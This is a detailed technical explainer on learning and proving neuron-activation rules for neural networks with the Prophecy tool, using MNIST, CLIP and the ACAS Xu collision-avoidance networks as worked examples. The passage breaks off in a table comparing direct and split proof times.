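# Neuron-activation rules for verifying, repairing and monitoring neural networks, and the evidence for their use on vision-language models

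## What an activation rule is and how it is learned

An activation rule states that if certain neurons in a neural network have values in certain ranges, then the network's output has a certain property, such as labelling an image as a 5. Researchers use these rules as intermediate steps in proofs about a network and as specifications of correct behaviour. They also use them as targets for repair, which corrects specified errors through small changes to a trained network's weights, and as run-time monitors, which check each new input while the network is in use. The method's inventors first applied it to small networks that classify handwritten digits or advise unmanned aircraft on turns. They have since tried it on CLIP, a vision-language model (VLM), which is a model trained on images and text together. CLIP matches images with captions, whereas generative VLMs answer in text.

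A feed-forward neural network turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, into another, such as a score for each possible class. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant (the bias) and applies a simple non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. The usual function in this research is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns all others into zero. The last layer of a classification network outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

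A ReLU neuron is on when its activation is above zero and off when it is zero. In the NASA slides *SafeDNN*, Pasareanu compares such neurons to conditional statements in a program, because each one passes the sum on if it is positive and returns zero otherwise. The list of neurons that are on for a given input then resembles the path a program takes through its branches. Program analysts often describe a program's behaviour one path at a time.

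Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, turned that comparison into a method. They pick some of the network's neurons, state for each whether it must be on or off, and leave the rest free. If σ stands for this pattern, F for the network and P for a statement about the output, the rule reads:

> For every input X: if σ(X) holds, then P(F(X)) holds.

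The postcondition P is what the rule should guarantee. The user supplies it, and it is usually simple, such as "the predicted class is 5". The method has to find the pattern. When all the chosen neurons are in one layer l, the rule is that, for every input, if the pattern holds at layer l, then P holds. Such a rule, or its condition, is also called a decision pattern, layer property or neuron pattern.

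A solver is a program that either proves a statement for all inputs in a region or returns a counterexample. It can sometimes prove that the postcondition holds for every input that satisfies the pattern. Such a proof may be infeasible for large networks, so Gopinath and colleagues also allowed the weaker claim that the postcondition holds for these inputs with at least some chosen probability. Test data can support the weaker claim but cannot prove the stronger one, however many examples agree with it.

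The method later became a tool called Prophecy. Gopinath (2021) already used that name in *Understanding and Verifying Neural Networks*, a talk at a formal methods workshop, and listed applications to image classifiers, aircraft turn advisories, centre-line tracking for aircraft and object detectors. The original code remained a prototype that users had to edit by hand for each new kind of rule, and they had to call the solver separately. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025), a preprint from September 2025, described a rebuilt version with separate commands for learning rules, proving them and monitoring new inputs. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2026) demonstrated the tool under the same title at ICSE, a software engineering conference, in April 2026.

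### A network small enough to check by hand

The 2019 paper has a running example with two inputs, two hidden layers of two neurons each and two output scores. All biases are zero. With the letters A and B for the neurons of layer one, and C and D for those of layer two, the whole network is:

- A = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
- B = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- C = ReLU(0.5·A − 0.2·B)
- D = ReLU(−0.5·A + 0.1·B)
- y₁ = C − D
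- y₂ = −C + D

The network predicts class 1 when y₁ is larger than y₂. For the input (1, −1), neuron A receives 1 − (−1) = 2 and passes it on, while B receives 0, so it is off. Neuron C then receives 0.5 × 2 = 1, and D receives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The output is (1, −1), so the network predicts class 1.

Gopinath and colleagues draw a rule from this computation on one input that covers infinitely many inputs. The rule is that if A is on and B is off, the network predicts class 1. A is on only when x₁ − x₂ > 0. B is off only when x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, and it then contributes nothing to layer two. Neuron C therefore receives 0.5(x₁ − x₂), which is positive, while D receives −0.5(x₁ − x₂) and stays at zero. The two scores are 0.5(x₁ − x₂) and −0.5(x₁ − x₂), so the first is always larger.

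The rule needs both conditions. Without the condition on B, it would cover the input (4, 3), where A is 1, B is 7, C is 0 and D is 0.2. The output there is (−0.2, 0.2), so the network predicts class 2. Without the condition on A, the rule would cover (−1, 0), where every neuron is off and the two scores tie at zero. A pattern is minimal if removing any condition would break the rule. Minimal patterns are desirable because every extra condition excludes inputs. Minimality also matters for neural activation patterns (NAPs), which are on/off patterns shared by most inputs of one class. Some researchers use a NAP as a specification for its class, and *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* is about finding minimal NAPs.

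### Input properties and layer properties

The rule on A and B is an input property, which means that if its pattern constrains a neuron, it also constrains every neuron that feeds into that one, all the way back to the input. A and B meet this condition because they read the inputs directly, so no other neurons feed into them. The inputs that satisfy such a pattern always form a convex region, one in which the straight line between any two points stays inside, even though the network as a whole computes a highly non-convex function.

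This is because fixing each neuron as on or off removes the network's only non-linear step. Each neuron in layer one receives a weighted sum of the inputs plus a bias. It outputs that sum if the pattern marks it as on and zero if the pattern marks it as off, so its output is a linear function of the input. Neurons in layer two add up these linear functions, so what they receive is also linear in the input, and the same argument applies to each later layer. Each condition in the pattern therefore becomes one linear inequality on the input X, W·X + b > 0 for a neuron that is on and W·X + b ≤ 0 for one that is off, where W and b are constants computed from the network's weights. Each inequality keeps the inputs on one side of a flat boundary, and the overlap of any number of such sides is convex. In the small network, the overlap is the wedge of the plane where x₁ − x₂ > 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.

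A practical weakness of input properties is that their support (the number of inputs in a dataset that satisfy the rule) is small. A pattern that copies the state of every neuron for one image may hold for hardly any other image. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also define layer properties, which constrain neurons in a single layer and leave earlier layers unconstrained.

In the small network, "C on, D off" is a layer property for class 1, because it makes y₁ equal to C, which is positive, and y₂ equal to −C. The input (1, −1) satisfies it with B off, while (1, 0) satisfies it with B on, since A and B are both 1, C is 0.3 and D is 0. Describing a layer property in terms of inputs therefore requires checking every possible on/off combination of the earlier neurons. Each combination that can occur gives one convex region, and the layer property covers the union of these regions.

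A union of convex regions need not be convex. The two wedges that make up "C on, D off" together form a convex region, but the region for "C off", which guarantees that class 1 does not outscore class 2, is not convex. Neuron C is off at (−2, −2) and at (8, 4), but at their midpoint, (3, 1), A is 2 and B is 4, so C receives 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 and is on.

Layer properties can have much higher support than input properties. Gopinath and colleagues extracted both kinds of rule from a network with ten layers of ten neurons, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. Their three input properties for the digit 0 had supports of 217, 1,928 and 2,010 images, while a layer property for the same digit, on six neurons of layer seven, had a support of 5,333. An input property for the digit 9 that constrained all ten layers held for only one image.

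Another hope is that layer properties group inputs by meaning. When the same researchers generated new images from regions inside their rules, the images from one input property looked alike, while those from one layer property showed the same digit written in different ways. This is an impression from a handful of pictures, and the researchers did not measure the effect.

### Learning a rule from data

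The two kinds of rule are found by different searches. For an input property, Gopinath and colleagues start from one input with the desired output and record whether each neuron is on or off. They then drop the conditions on one whole layer at a time, beginning with the last, and use a solver after each step to check whether the postcondition still follows. If dropping a layer's conditions breaks the rule, they restore them and try dropping them one neuron at a time. For the input (1, −1), the starting pattern is "A on, B off, C on, D off". The search drops the conditions on layer two and keeps both conditions on layer one, which gives the rule proved by hand above. The number of solver calls is at most the number of layers plus the number of neurons in the widest layer, but each call can be slow.

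Prophecy learns layer properties with a procedure that takes less computation and needs a solver only at the end, if at all. Nearly all later work built on activation rules depends on this procedure.

1. The program runs the network on every input in a dataset and records the activations at one layer, either as plain numbers or as on/off states.
2. It labels each input according to the postcondition.
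3. It fits a decision tree that predicts the label from the recorded activations.
4. It follows each path from the root of the tree to a leaf and keeps the paths that end in a pure leaf, one where all the training inputs have the same label. Each such path is a rule.
5. It tests the rules on held-out data, inputs that played no part in fitting the tree.

The labels in step 2 determine what the rules are about. With Prophecy, users can label each input by the class the network predicts or by whether that prediction is correct. A combined option uses the predicted class when it is correct and puts all misclassified inputs into one extra category, labeled 1000. Users compute any other labels themselves. For example, for a network that estimates the noise of an aircraft wing section, the tool's developers counted an estimate as correct if it was off by no more than 0.192, the network's average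 error on its training data.

A solver cannot check rules about correctness as it can rules about predictions, because the network does not compute the true answer and nobody has it for inputs outside the dataset. For the wing-section network, the developers had to replace "the estimate is correct" with "the estimate falls within a certain range" before they could use a solver.

A decision tree (step 3) is a flow chart of yes-or-no questions. The learning program picks the question that best separates the labels, splits the data by the answer, and repeats this within each part. Here each question is about one neuron, so a path from root to leaf is a list of conditions on neurons joined by "and", which is the form an activation rule needs. These paths also tend to be short, and rules with fewer conditions have more support.

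The 2019 paper illustrates the procedure on five inputs to the small network, with the states of A and B as data and "class 1 wins" as postcondition:

| Input | A | B | Class 1 wins? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, −1) | on | off | yes |
| (1, 0) | on | on | yes |
| (4, 3) | on | on | no |
| (0, 1) | off | on | no |

The inputs (1, 0) and (4, 3) both turn A and B on but have opposite labels. No further split on which layer-one neurons are on can separate them, so their leaf is impure and yields no rule. The two inputs with A on and B off form a pure leaf, and the path to it is again the rule from the hand proof.

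The same five inputs also fit a shorter rule, "if B is off, class 1 wins", which the input (−1, 0) showed to be false. B is off in only two rows and class 1 wins in both, so a tree that split on B first would put them in a pure leaf and stop splitting there. A leaf's purity describes only the training inputs that reached it, and the fewer there are, the weaker the evidence for the rule. This is why step 5 is needed, and why Gopinath and colleagues call the extracted rules "likely" properties until a solver has confirmed them.

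More data inside the leaf would also help. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, use many randomised decision trees to propose regions of the input space (not patterns of neurons) in which a property should hold, then refine them by active resampling. Unlike a single tree fitted once to a fixed dataset, this method gives statistical guarantees on how pure the regions are and how much of the space they cover.

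### Thresholds, and which layer to use

The 2019 method recorded only whether a neuron was on or off. The current tool can also learn threshold rules, which compare each chosen neuron's value with a learned number. An example is "neuron 4 is above 0.7 and neuron 2 is at most 5.02". An on/off pattern is a threshold rule in which every threshold is zero.

Threshold rules can draw distinctions that on/off patterns miss, such as between an image that barely switches a neuron on and one that does so strongly. They also work at places in a network where values run below zero and "off" has no natural meaning. The geometry is mostly unchanged, since a threshold rule still describes a convex region in the space of the layer's values and a union of convex regions in the input space of a ReLU network. However, there are many more possible rules. The tree has only one way to split an on/off neuron, but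 it can split a numerical one between any two values in the training data. With many neurons and few inputs, some split will separate the labels by luck, so held-out tests matter even more for threshold rules.

Learning a rule also requires choosing a layer. A rule very close to the output can be trivial, because a condition on the last layer's scores only restates the prediction. Neurons close to the input respond to simple local features, so a rule there needs many of them to identify a class. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman usually choose a dense layer near the output, in which every neuron receives input from all the neurons in the previous layer, because they say such layers tend to hold the logic behind the model's decisions. This is a rule of thumb, and the tool lets users learn rules at all dense layers and compare them.

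One experiment in the 2019 paper compared two layers by using their rules as shortcuts. The network runs up to a certain layer, and if the activations there match a rule, it returns that rule's class and skips the remaining layers. The network had eight hidden layers and an accuracy of 99.43% on MNIST. Gopinath and colleagues learned rules at its first max-pooling layer, which has 4,608 neurons and condenses the previous layer's output, and kept the rules that were right often enough on 5,000 validation images. With the accuracy threshold for rules set at 98%, the shortcuts cut running time by 22%, and the network's accuracy fell to 99.03%. Its error rate rose from 0.57% to 0.97%, which is about 70% more mistakes. The saving and the loss of accuracy were both smaller at the second max-pooling layer, as one would expect, since that layer is nearer the output and its rules replace less of the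 network.

### What the scores of a learned rule mean

Three numbers describe how a rule performs on a dataset. Support is the number of inputs that satisfy the rule. Precision is the share of those inputs for which the postcondition holds. Among all inputs for which the postcondition holds, recall is the share that satisfy the rule. Precision should be compared with the base rate, which is the share of all inputs for which the postcondition holds. An uninformative rule would have a precision equal to the base rate, so a precision of 95% is impressive when the base rate is 10% but worthless when the base rate is also 95%.

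In their 2025 paper, Gopinath and colleagues give three example rules for another MNIST classifier, whose last two layers are dense, with 32 and 10 neurons. The postcondition was correct classification, with a separate category for each digit and one more for misclassified images.

| Rule | Postcondition | Training support | Training recall | Test precision | Test recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
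| On/off pattern, 32-neuron layer | correctly classified as 2 | 917 | 15.66% | 94.66% | 18.44% |
| Threshold rule, 10-neuron layer | correctly classified as 5 | 4,332 | 80.86% | 100% | 78.18% |
| Threshold rule, 32-neuron layer | misclassified | 54 | 50.29% | 80% | 30% |

Training precision is necessarily 100% for all three, because the tool keeps only pure leaves, which are leaves with no exceptions among the training inputs. It is therefore not evidence in favour of a rule.

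The rule for the digit 2 fixes the states of 15 neurons. Its precision remains high on test images, at a reported 94.66%, which is far above the base rate because correctly classified 2s make up only about a tenth of the images. (The paper may have swapped two digits, since its F1 score for this rule, a standard average of precision and recall, is 31.11, which fits a precision of 99.46%.) But more than four out of five correctly classified 2s do not match the pattern. Other rules may cover many of these, since a tree usually has several leaves for the same label, each with its own rule. Proving or monitoring this one rule gives no information about the 2s that don't match it.

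The rule for the digit 5 does best on every measure, and much of the reason is that it applies to the last layer, whose ten neurons appear to be the scores for the ten digits. The rule requires the neuron for 5 to be above roughly 2,200 and places upper limits on the other nine. In other words, the network predicts a 5 when the score for 5 is high and the others are not too high. It is useful to have this in a checkable form, but it reveals little about how the network recognises a 5.

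Rules of the third kind, which pick out errors, would be the most useful for monitoring, but they are the hardest to learn because a good classifier makes so few errors to learn from. This one is based on 54 training images and puts seven conditions on five neurons. Its precision fell from 100% on training images to 80% on test images, and its recall fell from 50% to 30%, a much steeper drop than for the two digit rules. A precision of 80% is still far better than chance, because errors are rare on MNIST. All three rules were picked to illustrate the tool, so they show that gaps between training and test results occur, but not how large the gap is for a typical rule.

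## Proving that a rule always holds

To check a rule, a solver searches for an input X that satisfies the pattern σ but violates the postcondition P, so that σ(X) is true and P(F(X)) is false. If the solver shows that no such input exists, it returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), which proves that the rule holds for every input. If it finds one, it returns "sat" (satisfiable) and gives the input as a counterexample. The solver may also run out of time without settling whether the rule holds.

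The small network from the previous section gives an example of each answer. For the rule "if A is on and B is off, class 1 wins", the solver looks for an input with x₁ − x₂ > 0, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and y₁ ≤ y₂. The hand proof showed that the first two conditions always make y₁ larger than y₂, so the query is unsatisfiable. The shorter rule "if B is off, class 1 wins" drops the first condition, and the solver can then return the counterexample (−1, 0), where the two scores tie at zero.

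The result can depend on how ties are treated. With B off, class 2's output y₂ can equal class 1's output y₁ but never exceed it, so a query for y₂ > y₁ would be unsatisfiable and the shorter rule would pass.

### Why ReLU networks are hard to check

Once every neuron's on/off state is fixed, the query is a list of linear inequalities, which linear programming solves quickly. Neurons whose state isn't fixed make the query hard, because n neurons can have up to 2ⁿ on/off combinations. The small network has up to 16, but the MNIST network with ten layers of ten neurons has up to about 10³⁰. The problem is NP-complete (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024, *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*), so no known algorithm avoids exponential time in the worst case.

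Each neuron that an on/off pattern fixes halves the number of possible combinations, so a pattern on k of n neurons leaves at most 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ. In the small network, "A on, B off" leaves four combinations of C and D, of which only "C on, D off" can occur. Threshold rules reduce the number less reliably, because a condition such as "above 0.7" fixes a neuron as on, while "at most 5.02" allows both states.

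Solvers also fix some neurons as active or inactive on their own. They compute a range for the sum each neuron receives, and if the range does not cross zero, the neuron is stable and needs no case split. Duong and colleagues work through an example with four hidden ReLU neurons and two inputs, one between −2 and 2 and the other between −1 and 1. The property to prove is that the first output score is always higher than the second.

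A rough estimate puts the sum for one neuron between −0.16 and 0.9. Linear programming narrows this to between 0 and 0.9, so the solver can treat the neuron as always on. It then splits the problem into two cases, with another neuron either off or on. When that neuron is off, the lowest possible first score is 0.0001 above the highest possible second score, so the solver can rule out a counterexample in this case. When the neuron is on, the lowest possible first score is 0.0941 below the highest possible second score. This case could still contain a counterexample, so the solver splits it on one more neuron. It continues until it has ruled out every case or found a counterexample.

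Each branch of this search is an on/off pattern of neurons, so closing a branch proves an activation rule for the inputs under consideration. A learned rule lets the solver start partway down the search tree.

Duong and colleagues also measured how much detecting stable neurons helps. They used 51 problems on MNIST classifiers, chosen because two leading solvers could not finish them within 200 seconds, and allowed 15 minutes for each. The baseline solver, NeuralSAT, solved 4. A version that explored branches in parallel solved 14, and adding stable neuron detection raised this to 38. Adding restarts, which abandon an unpromising search but keep the information gained from it, raised the total to 48.

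### How Prophecy builds its queries

Prophecy sends its queries to Marabou, the successor to the Reluplex solver. The procedure in the 2025 paper by Gopinath and colleagues has four steps:

1. For the class that the user names, Prophecy picks the rule with the largest support.
2. It collects the training inputs that satisfy this rule and notes the smallest and largest value of every input variable, such as each pixel. It does the same for every neuron in the rule's layer. The two sets of ranges form one box in the input space and one in the space of the layer's activations.
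3. For each rival class, it asks Marabou for an input that lies in both boxes and gives the rival a higher score than the rule's own class. Ten digits require nine queries. Each "unsat" strikes one rival off the list, and if none remain, the proof is complete.
4. If a query returns a counterexample or times out, Prophecy shrinks the region. It replaces the ranges for the layer with the exact activations of one supporting input and tries again. If that also fails, it fixes the input variables to the values of that same input.

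Gopinath and colleagues pick the rule with the most support, meaning the one that the most examples agree with, because they consider it the most likely to pass. But having more examples also tends to produce larger boxes, which give the solver more to search.

A network that estimates a number has no classes to compare, so the user sets limits on its output instead. For the wing-noise network, the limits are 0.192 below the smallest output among the supporting inputs and 0.192 above the largest.

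### What a successful run proves

If step 3 succeeds for every rival class, it proves that no rival scores higher than the rule's class on any input in the input box whose activations fall in the layer box. Ties are still possible because the query only covers strictly higher scores.

This proves the rule only for inputs inside the boxes. Gopinath and colleagues describe step 3 as an attempt to prove the rule on the entire region that satisfies it, and they call the boxes over-approximations. The boxes enclose all the training inputs that satisfy the rule, but other inputs can satisfy it and lie outside. For example, if a certain pixel is black in every supporting image, it must also be black in the box, so the proof does not cover the same digit with a white speck at that pixel, even if that image still satisfies the rule's conditions.

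The small network illustrates this gap. In the five-row table of the previous section, the inputs (0, −1) and (1, −1) satisfy "A on, B off", with A equal to 1 and 2 respectively. The boxes built from them restrict x₁ to between 0 and 1, x₂ to −1, A to between 1 and 2, and B to 0. The inputs inside these boxes form a line segment, whereas the rule covers an infinite wedge that also contains points such as (−1, −2).

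A false rule can pass the same test. The rule "If B is off, class 1 wins" has the same two supporting inputs and therefore the same boxes. Class 1 wins everywhere on the segment, so the procedure would report success even though the rule fails at (−1, 0).

Counterexamples from step 3 are more conclusive than proofs. The bounds of the layer box come from inputs that satisfy the rule, so every combination of activations in the box satisfies it too. If the solver finds an input there that gets the wrong class, the rule is false, even if a later proof succeeds on a smaller region.

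The smaller regions in step 4 add almost nothing. The last query fixes a single training input that the network is already known to classify as required, so it cannot fail. Gopinath and colleagues include it to ensure that the algorithm ends. The query before it, which fixes only the layer's activations, is also trivial in a plain feed-forward network. Later layers receive only those activations, so every input that produces them gives the same output as the known input. A successful proof is therefore informative only if it covers the full boxes.

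### Two rules for handwritten digits

Gopinath and colleagues ran the procedure on two of the MNIST rules in the previous section's last table. For the digit 5, they used the threshold rule on the final ten neurons, and Marabou answered all nine queries with "unsat" on the full boxes in 15 seconds. So for every image in the boxes, none of the other nine digits has a higher score than 5. (The paper prints this inequality in reverse, with every other digit scoring higher than 5, which is the condition for a counterexample. Its pseudocode for the query has the opposite slip and asks for an input where the rule's own class wins.)

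If the ten neurons are the class scores, most of this result follows from the rule alone. The rule requires a score of at least 2,202.6 for 5 and at most 1,778.3 for eight of the other digits, which settles eight of the nine queries. It doesn't settle the query for 9, because it allows that digit a score of up to 2,664.

The on/off rule for the digit 2 was a harder test because it applies one layer earlier. In a 20-minute run on the full boxes, Marabou excluded the digits 4 to 9 but timed out on 0, 1 and 3, so it is still unknown whether the boxes contain an image that the network labels as one of those three. Gopinath and colleagues point out that a partial proof like this still gives robustness against particular mistakes, which is useful when some mistakes are worse than others.

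Both proofs establish only what the network predicts, so an image inside the boxes could still show a badly written 6 that the network labels as a 5. Two examples are also too few to estimate how often the procedure succeeds.

### Adding neurons after a counterexample

In the 2019 method, Gopinath and colleagues instead responded to counterexamples by strengthening the rule itself. They looked for other neurons in the same layer whose on/off state was the same across all the known inputs that satisfied the pattern, and added those states to the pattern. If the solver still found a counterexample, they required every neuron in the layer to have the state it had for one of those inputs. If that failed too, they discarded the pattern.

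This method corrects the false rule that the box procedure would accept. The solver finds that (−1, 0) is a counterexample to "if B is off, class 1 wins". Both supporting inputs in the table have A on, so the refinement adds that condition. The solver can prove the resulting rule, "if A is on and B is off, class 1 wins", for the whole wedge.

The final attempt in the 2019 method is also a real test, because it fixes only whether each neuron is on or off, so the activations and the output can still vary. A rule that passes holds for every input that matches its pattern, without being restricted to a box around the training data, but it has lower support.

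Gopinath and colleagues also mention adding the counterexamples to the training data and relearning the decision tree. The new rules would avoid the known counterexamples, but each round could reveal others and require more solver calls.

### What failed proofs reveal

A counterexample can reveal a weakness in the network as well as in the rule, because it shares an activation pattern with inputs of one class but the network assigns it to another. Gopinath and colleagues therefore treat counterexamples as potential adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes that a person would hardly notice but that alter the network's answer. Some of their Reluplex checks on the ten-layer MNIST network produced such images, and the 2019 paper shows a few beside the originals.

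A counterexample is only a potential adversarial input, because the query does not require it to resemble any particular image. Prophecy's input box adds only a weak limit. Thousands of images support the rule for the digit 5, so the box lets many pixels vary widely, and a combination of permitted pixel values need not look like a digit. Researchers must check separately whether a counterexample is a realistic danger, by measuring its distance from real images or by looking at it. A time-out gives no information about adversarial inputs.

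Proved rules can also help with known errors. The 2019 paper starts from an image of a 1 that the network labels as a 2 and extracts an input property. A linear program then finds a wide box inside the property's convex region, so every input in the box satisfies the property. This is not guaranteed for Prophecy's boxes, which are drawn around data. Developers can draw any number of new images from the box that the network mislabels in the same way, and use them to study the error or retrain the network.

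### What current solvers can handle

Reluplex, which Gopinath and colleagues used in 2019, accepts only ReLU networks. Marabou accepts more kinds of network but is no longer among the strongest solvers. In the 2024 comparison by Duong and colleagues, Marabou proved 138 properties of small aircraft networks, one fewer than the best solvers. It reported errors on the larger CIFAR image classifiers and solved none of the hard MNIST problems.

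The best recent evidence comes from an annual competition for verification tools. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) does not rank Marabou, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) does not include it among the thirteen tools it lists. α,β-CROWN won in both years. It computes bounds on graphics processors and splits cases only when the bounds are too loose. Prophecy's developers say that their tool could work with other solvers, so Marabou's limits need not constrain it permanently.

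The 2026 competition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks. These are some of the networks involved:

| Benchmark | Type of network | Parameters | Inputs that can vary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (aircraft advisories) | fully connected, ReLU | 13,000 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 (images) | convolutional, residual | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 |
| VGGNet16 (images) | convolutional | 138 million | about 150,000 |
| cGAN (image generation) | convolutional and transformer | 0.5–68 million | 5 |
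| ViT (images) | vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 |

The table lists the problems the organisers set, not the ones the tools solved. The number of parameters is a poor measure of difficulty. The VGGNet16 problems range from changes to a single pixel to changes to all 150,528 input values, while the cGAN problems vary only five inputs, so a tool can divide the input space into small pieces instead of splitting cases by neuron. Most of the image problems test whether a label stays the same under small changes to one picture, whereas an activation rule can cover a much larger region containing thousands of very different pictures.

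An "unsat" is also only as trustworthy as the tool that reports it. One entrant, SobolBox, bases the answer on sampled outputs, and its developer calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". Two researchers built another entrant, vibecheck, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code, and it came second. The organisers can check a reported counterexample by running it through the network, but they count an "unsat" as wrong only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues add that many verification algorithms assume exact real numbers, but networks run with rounded ones, so results very close to a decision boundary can differ.

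Transformers, the type of network behind most vision-language models, are even harder to verify. Their central operation is attention, which updates the representation of each image patch or word with a weighted average of information from the others. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026) attributes the difficulty to two operations within attention. One multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. The other, softmax, turns the resulting scores into weights by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Neither operation is made of linear pieces, so the problem remains non-linear even after a solver has fixed every ReLU neuron. Tools enclose these operations between simpler upper and lower bounds, but if the bounds are too loose, the tool can't prove a property even when it is true.

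Researchers are still working on tighter bounds. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) bounds a weighted sum of softmax outputs when each score may vary within an interval. It proves that the sum reaches its extreme values when every score is at one end of its interval. With n scores there are 2ⁿ such combinations, but only about n need checking. The sum is largest when scores whose coefficients are above the resulting average are at their upper ends and the others are at their lower ends, so it is enough to sort the coefficients and try each cut-off. This gives the tightest valid bound possible from the intervals alone. The method let the researchers certify more inputs for attention models trained on the small-image datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10.

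The competition's ViT benchmark is on a similar scale. Its two transformers have two or three layers with three attention heads each. Its designers kept them shallow and narrow because full-sized transformers are hard to verify, and replaced layer normalisation, a standard part of transformers, with batch normalisation. The models classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and the task is to prove that the predicted label stays the same when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255.

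If a rule is at a late layer, a solver could skip most of a large network. The remaining layers compute the output from that layer's activations, so it is enough to prove that every combination of activations that satisfies the rule leads to the postcondition. However, the solver may raise a false alarm by returning a combination that violates the postcondition but that no real input produces. For CLIP, the remaining problem would still be large. Gopinath and colleagues learned its rules at the eighteenth layer of the image encoder, so the solver would still have to handle the attention layers above it. A single image produces 263,168 values at the eighteenth layer, more than three times the number of parameters in either of the benchmark's transformers.

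## Splitting the proofs of an aircraft collision-avoidance network

When verifying a whole network at once takes too much computation, an activation rule can serve as an intermediate step in the proof. Gopinath and colleagues tried this in 2019 on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its networks are far smaller than a transformer, but Reluplex could still take hours or even days to complete a single proof about one of them.

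### The network

ACAS Xu belongs to a family of systems under development at the US Federal Aviation Administration. It advises an aircraft on turns when another aircraft, the intruder, is nearby. Its seven inputs are the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder relative to the aircraft's heading, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The advisories are clear of conflict (no turn is needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3 degrees per second.

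The system originally looked up its advisories in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced the solver, explains that the table's size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so developers trained 45 neural networks to replace it. There is one network for each combination of five possible previous advisories and nine values of the time until loss of vertical separation. Together the networks need less than 3 megabytes.

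Each network takes the other five readings as inputs, has six fully connected hidden layers of 50 ReLU neurons each, and outputs one score per advisory. Unlike the digit classifiers, it chooses the option with the lowest score. Its 300 neurons have up to 2³⁰⁰ on/off combinations, or about 10⁹⁰.

Earlier certification work had included 1.5 million simulated encounters. Reluplex could instead search whole regions of inputs, and it found a fault. One network should have advised either "clear of conflict" or "weak left" throughout a certain region, but Reluplex returned an input for which the network advised something else. There had already been some signs in simulations of this discrepancy between the network and the original table.

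Gopinath and colleagues studied the network used when the previous advisory was "clear of conflict" and there were zero seconds until loss of vertical separation. They had 384,221 inputs with known labels.

### A rule as a halfway point

The properties that engineers want to prove about ACAS Xu have the form R ⇒ P, where R is a region of inputs and P is a postcondition such as "the advisory is clear of conflict". With a pattern σ at a middle layer, the proof splits into two steps:

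1. R ⇒ σ: every input in the region satisfies the pattern.
2. σ ⇒ P: every input that satisfies the pattern gets the right output.

Together, the two steps imply R ⇒ P. Logicians call a statement like σ an interpolant. Step 1 involves only the layers up to the pattern, so the solver searches a shorter network. Step 2 is an ordinary activation rule.

The small network from the first section shows how this works. Let R be the inputs with x₁ between 1 and 2 and x₂ between −4 and −2, and let P be "class 1 wins". In this region, x₁ − x₂ is at least 3 and x₁ + x₂ is at most 0, so neuron A is always on and neuron B is always off. This completes step 1 without using layer two. Step 2 is the earlier hand proof that "A on, B off" implies class 1.

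Step 2 doesn't depend on R, so it can be reused. Proving that class 1 also wins in another region only requires showing that the region satisfies the same pattern. Gopinath and colleagues list this reuse as an advantage in their 2025 description of Prophecy.

It is hard to find a pattern σ that works for both steps. Adding conditions to σ makes step 2 easier, because fewer inputs satisfy it, but makes step 1 harder, because every input in R must satisfy it. Step 1 can therefore fail even when R ⇒ P is true.

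### The rule at layer 5

Gopinath and colleagues learned rules for all five advisories at each of the first five hidden layers, which took about 45 seconds per layer. They found the following at layer 5:

| Advisory | Rules found | Largest support of a single rule |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 834 | 109,417 |
| Weak left | 776 | 120 |
| Weak right | 1,139 | 1,324 |
| Strong left | 1,745 | 2,097 |
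| Strong right | 1,590 | 2,133 |

(The paper gives the first support as 109,417 in its text and 109,147 in its table.)

The best clear-of-conflict rule covers 28% of inputs, more than twice as many as any rule at the other layers. This is partly because clear of conflict is by far the most common advisory. At layer 3, the rules that predict it together cover 249,771 inputs, or 65% of the data.

Rules for turns are much narrower, so it would take many of them to cover a region where the network should advise a turn. The researchers tested the splitting method on three properties, all with "clear of conflict" as the postcondition, which is the case where a single rule is most likely to help.

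The solver did not prove the rule as the decision tree had learned it, so Gopinath and colleagues had to strengthen it until it constrained 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The support of 109,417 is for the learned rule, whereas the proved rule applies only to inputs that put all 48 neurons in the states it specifies.

### Three properties

In the table below, coverage is the number of known inputs in the region that satisfy the learned layer 5 rule. All times are for Reluplex, which the researchers modified so it could constrain neurons inside the network.

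| Property | Where the intruder is | Coverage | Direct proof | Split proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36,000 to 60,760 feet away, to the left or behind, flying in almost the opposite direction, with both aircraft fast | 195 of 195 | 31 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 2 | 12,000 to 62,000 feet away, at least 40 degrees to either side, flying in almost the opposite direction, at any speed | 5,276 of 7,618 | no result after 12 hours | 1 hour, plus parallel jobs of up to 2 hours 10 minutes |
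| 3 | more than 55,947 feet away in any direction, and much slower than the aircraft itself | 256 of 441 | 5 hours | 6 minutes, plus parallel jobs of up to 1 hour 30 minutes |

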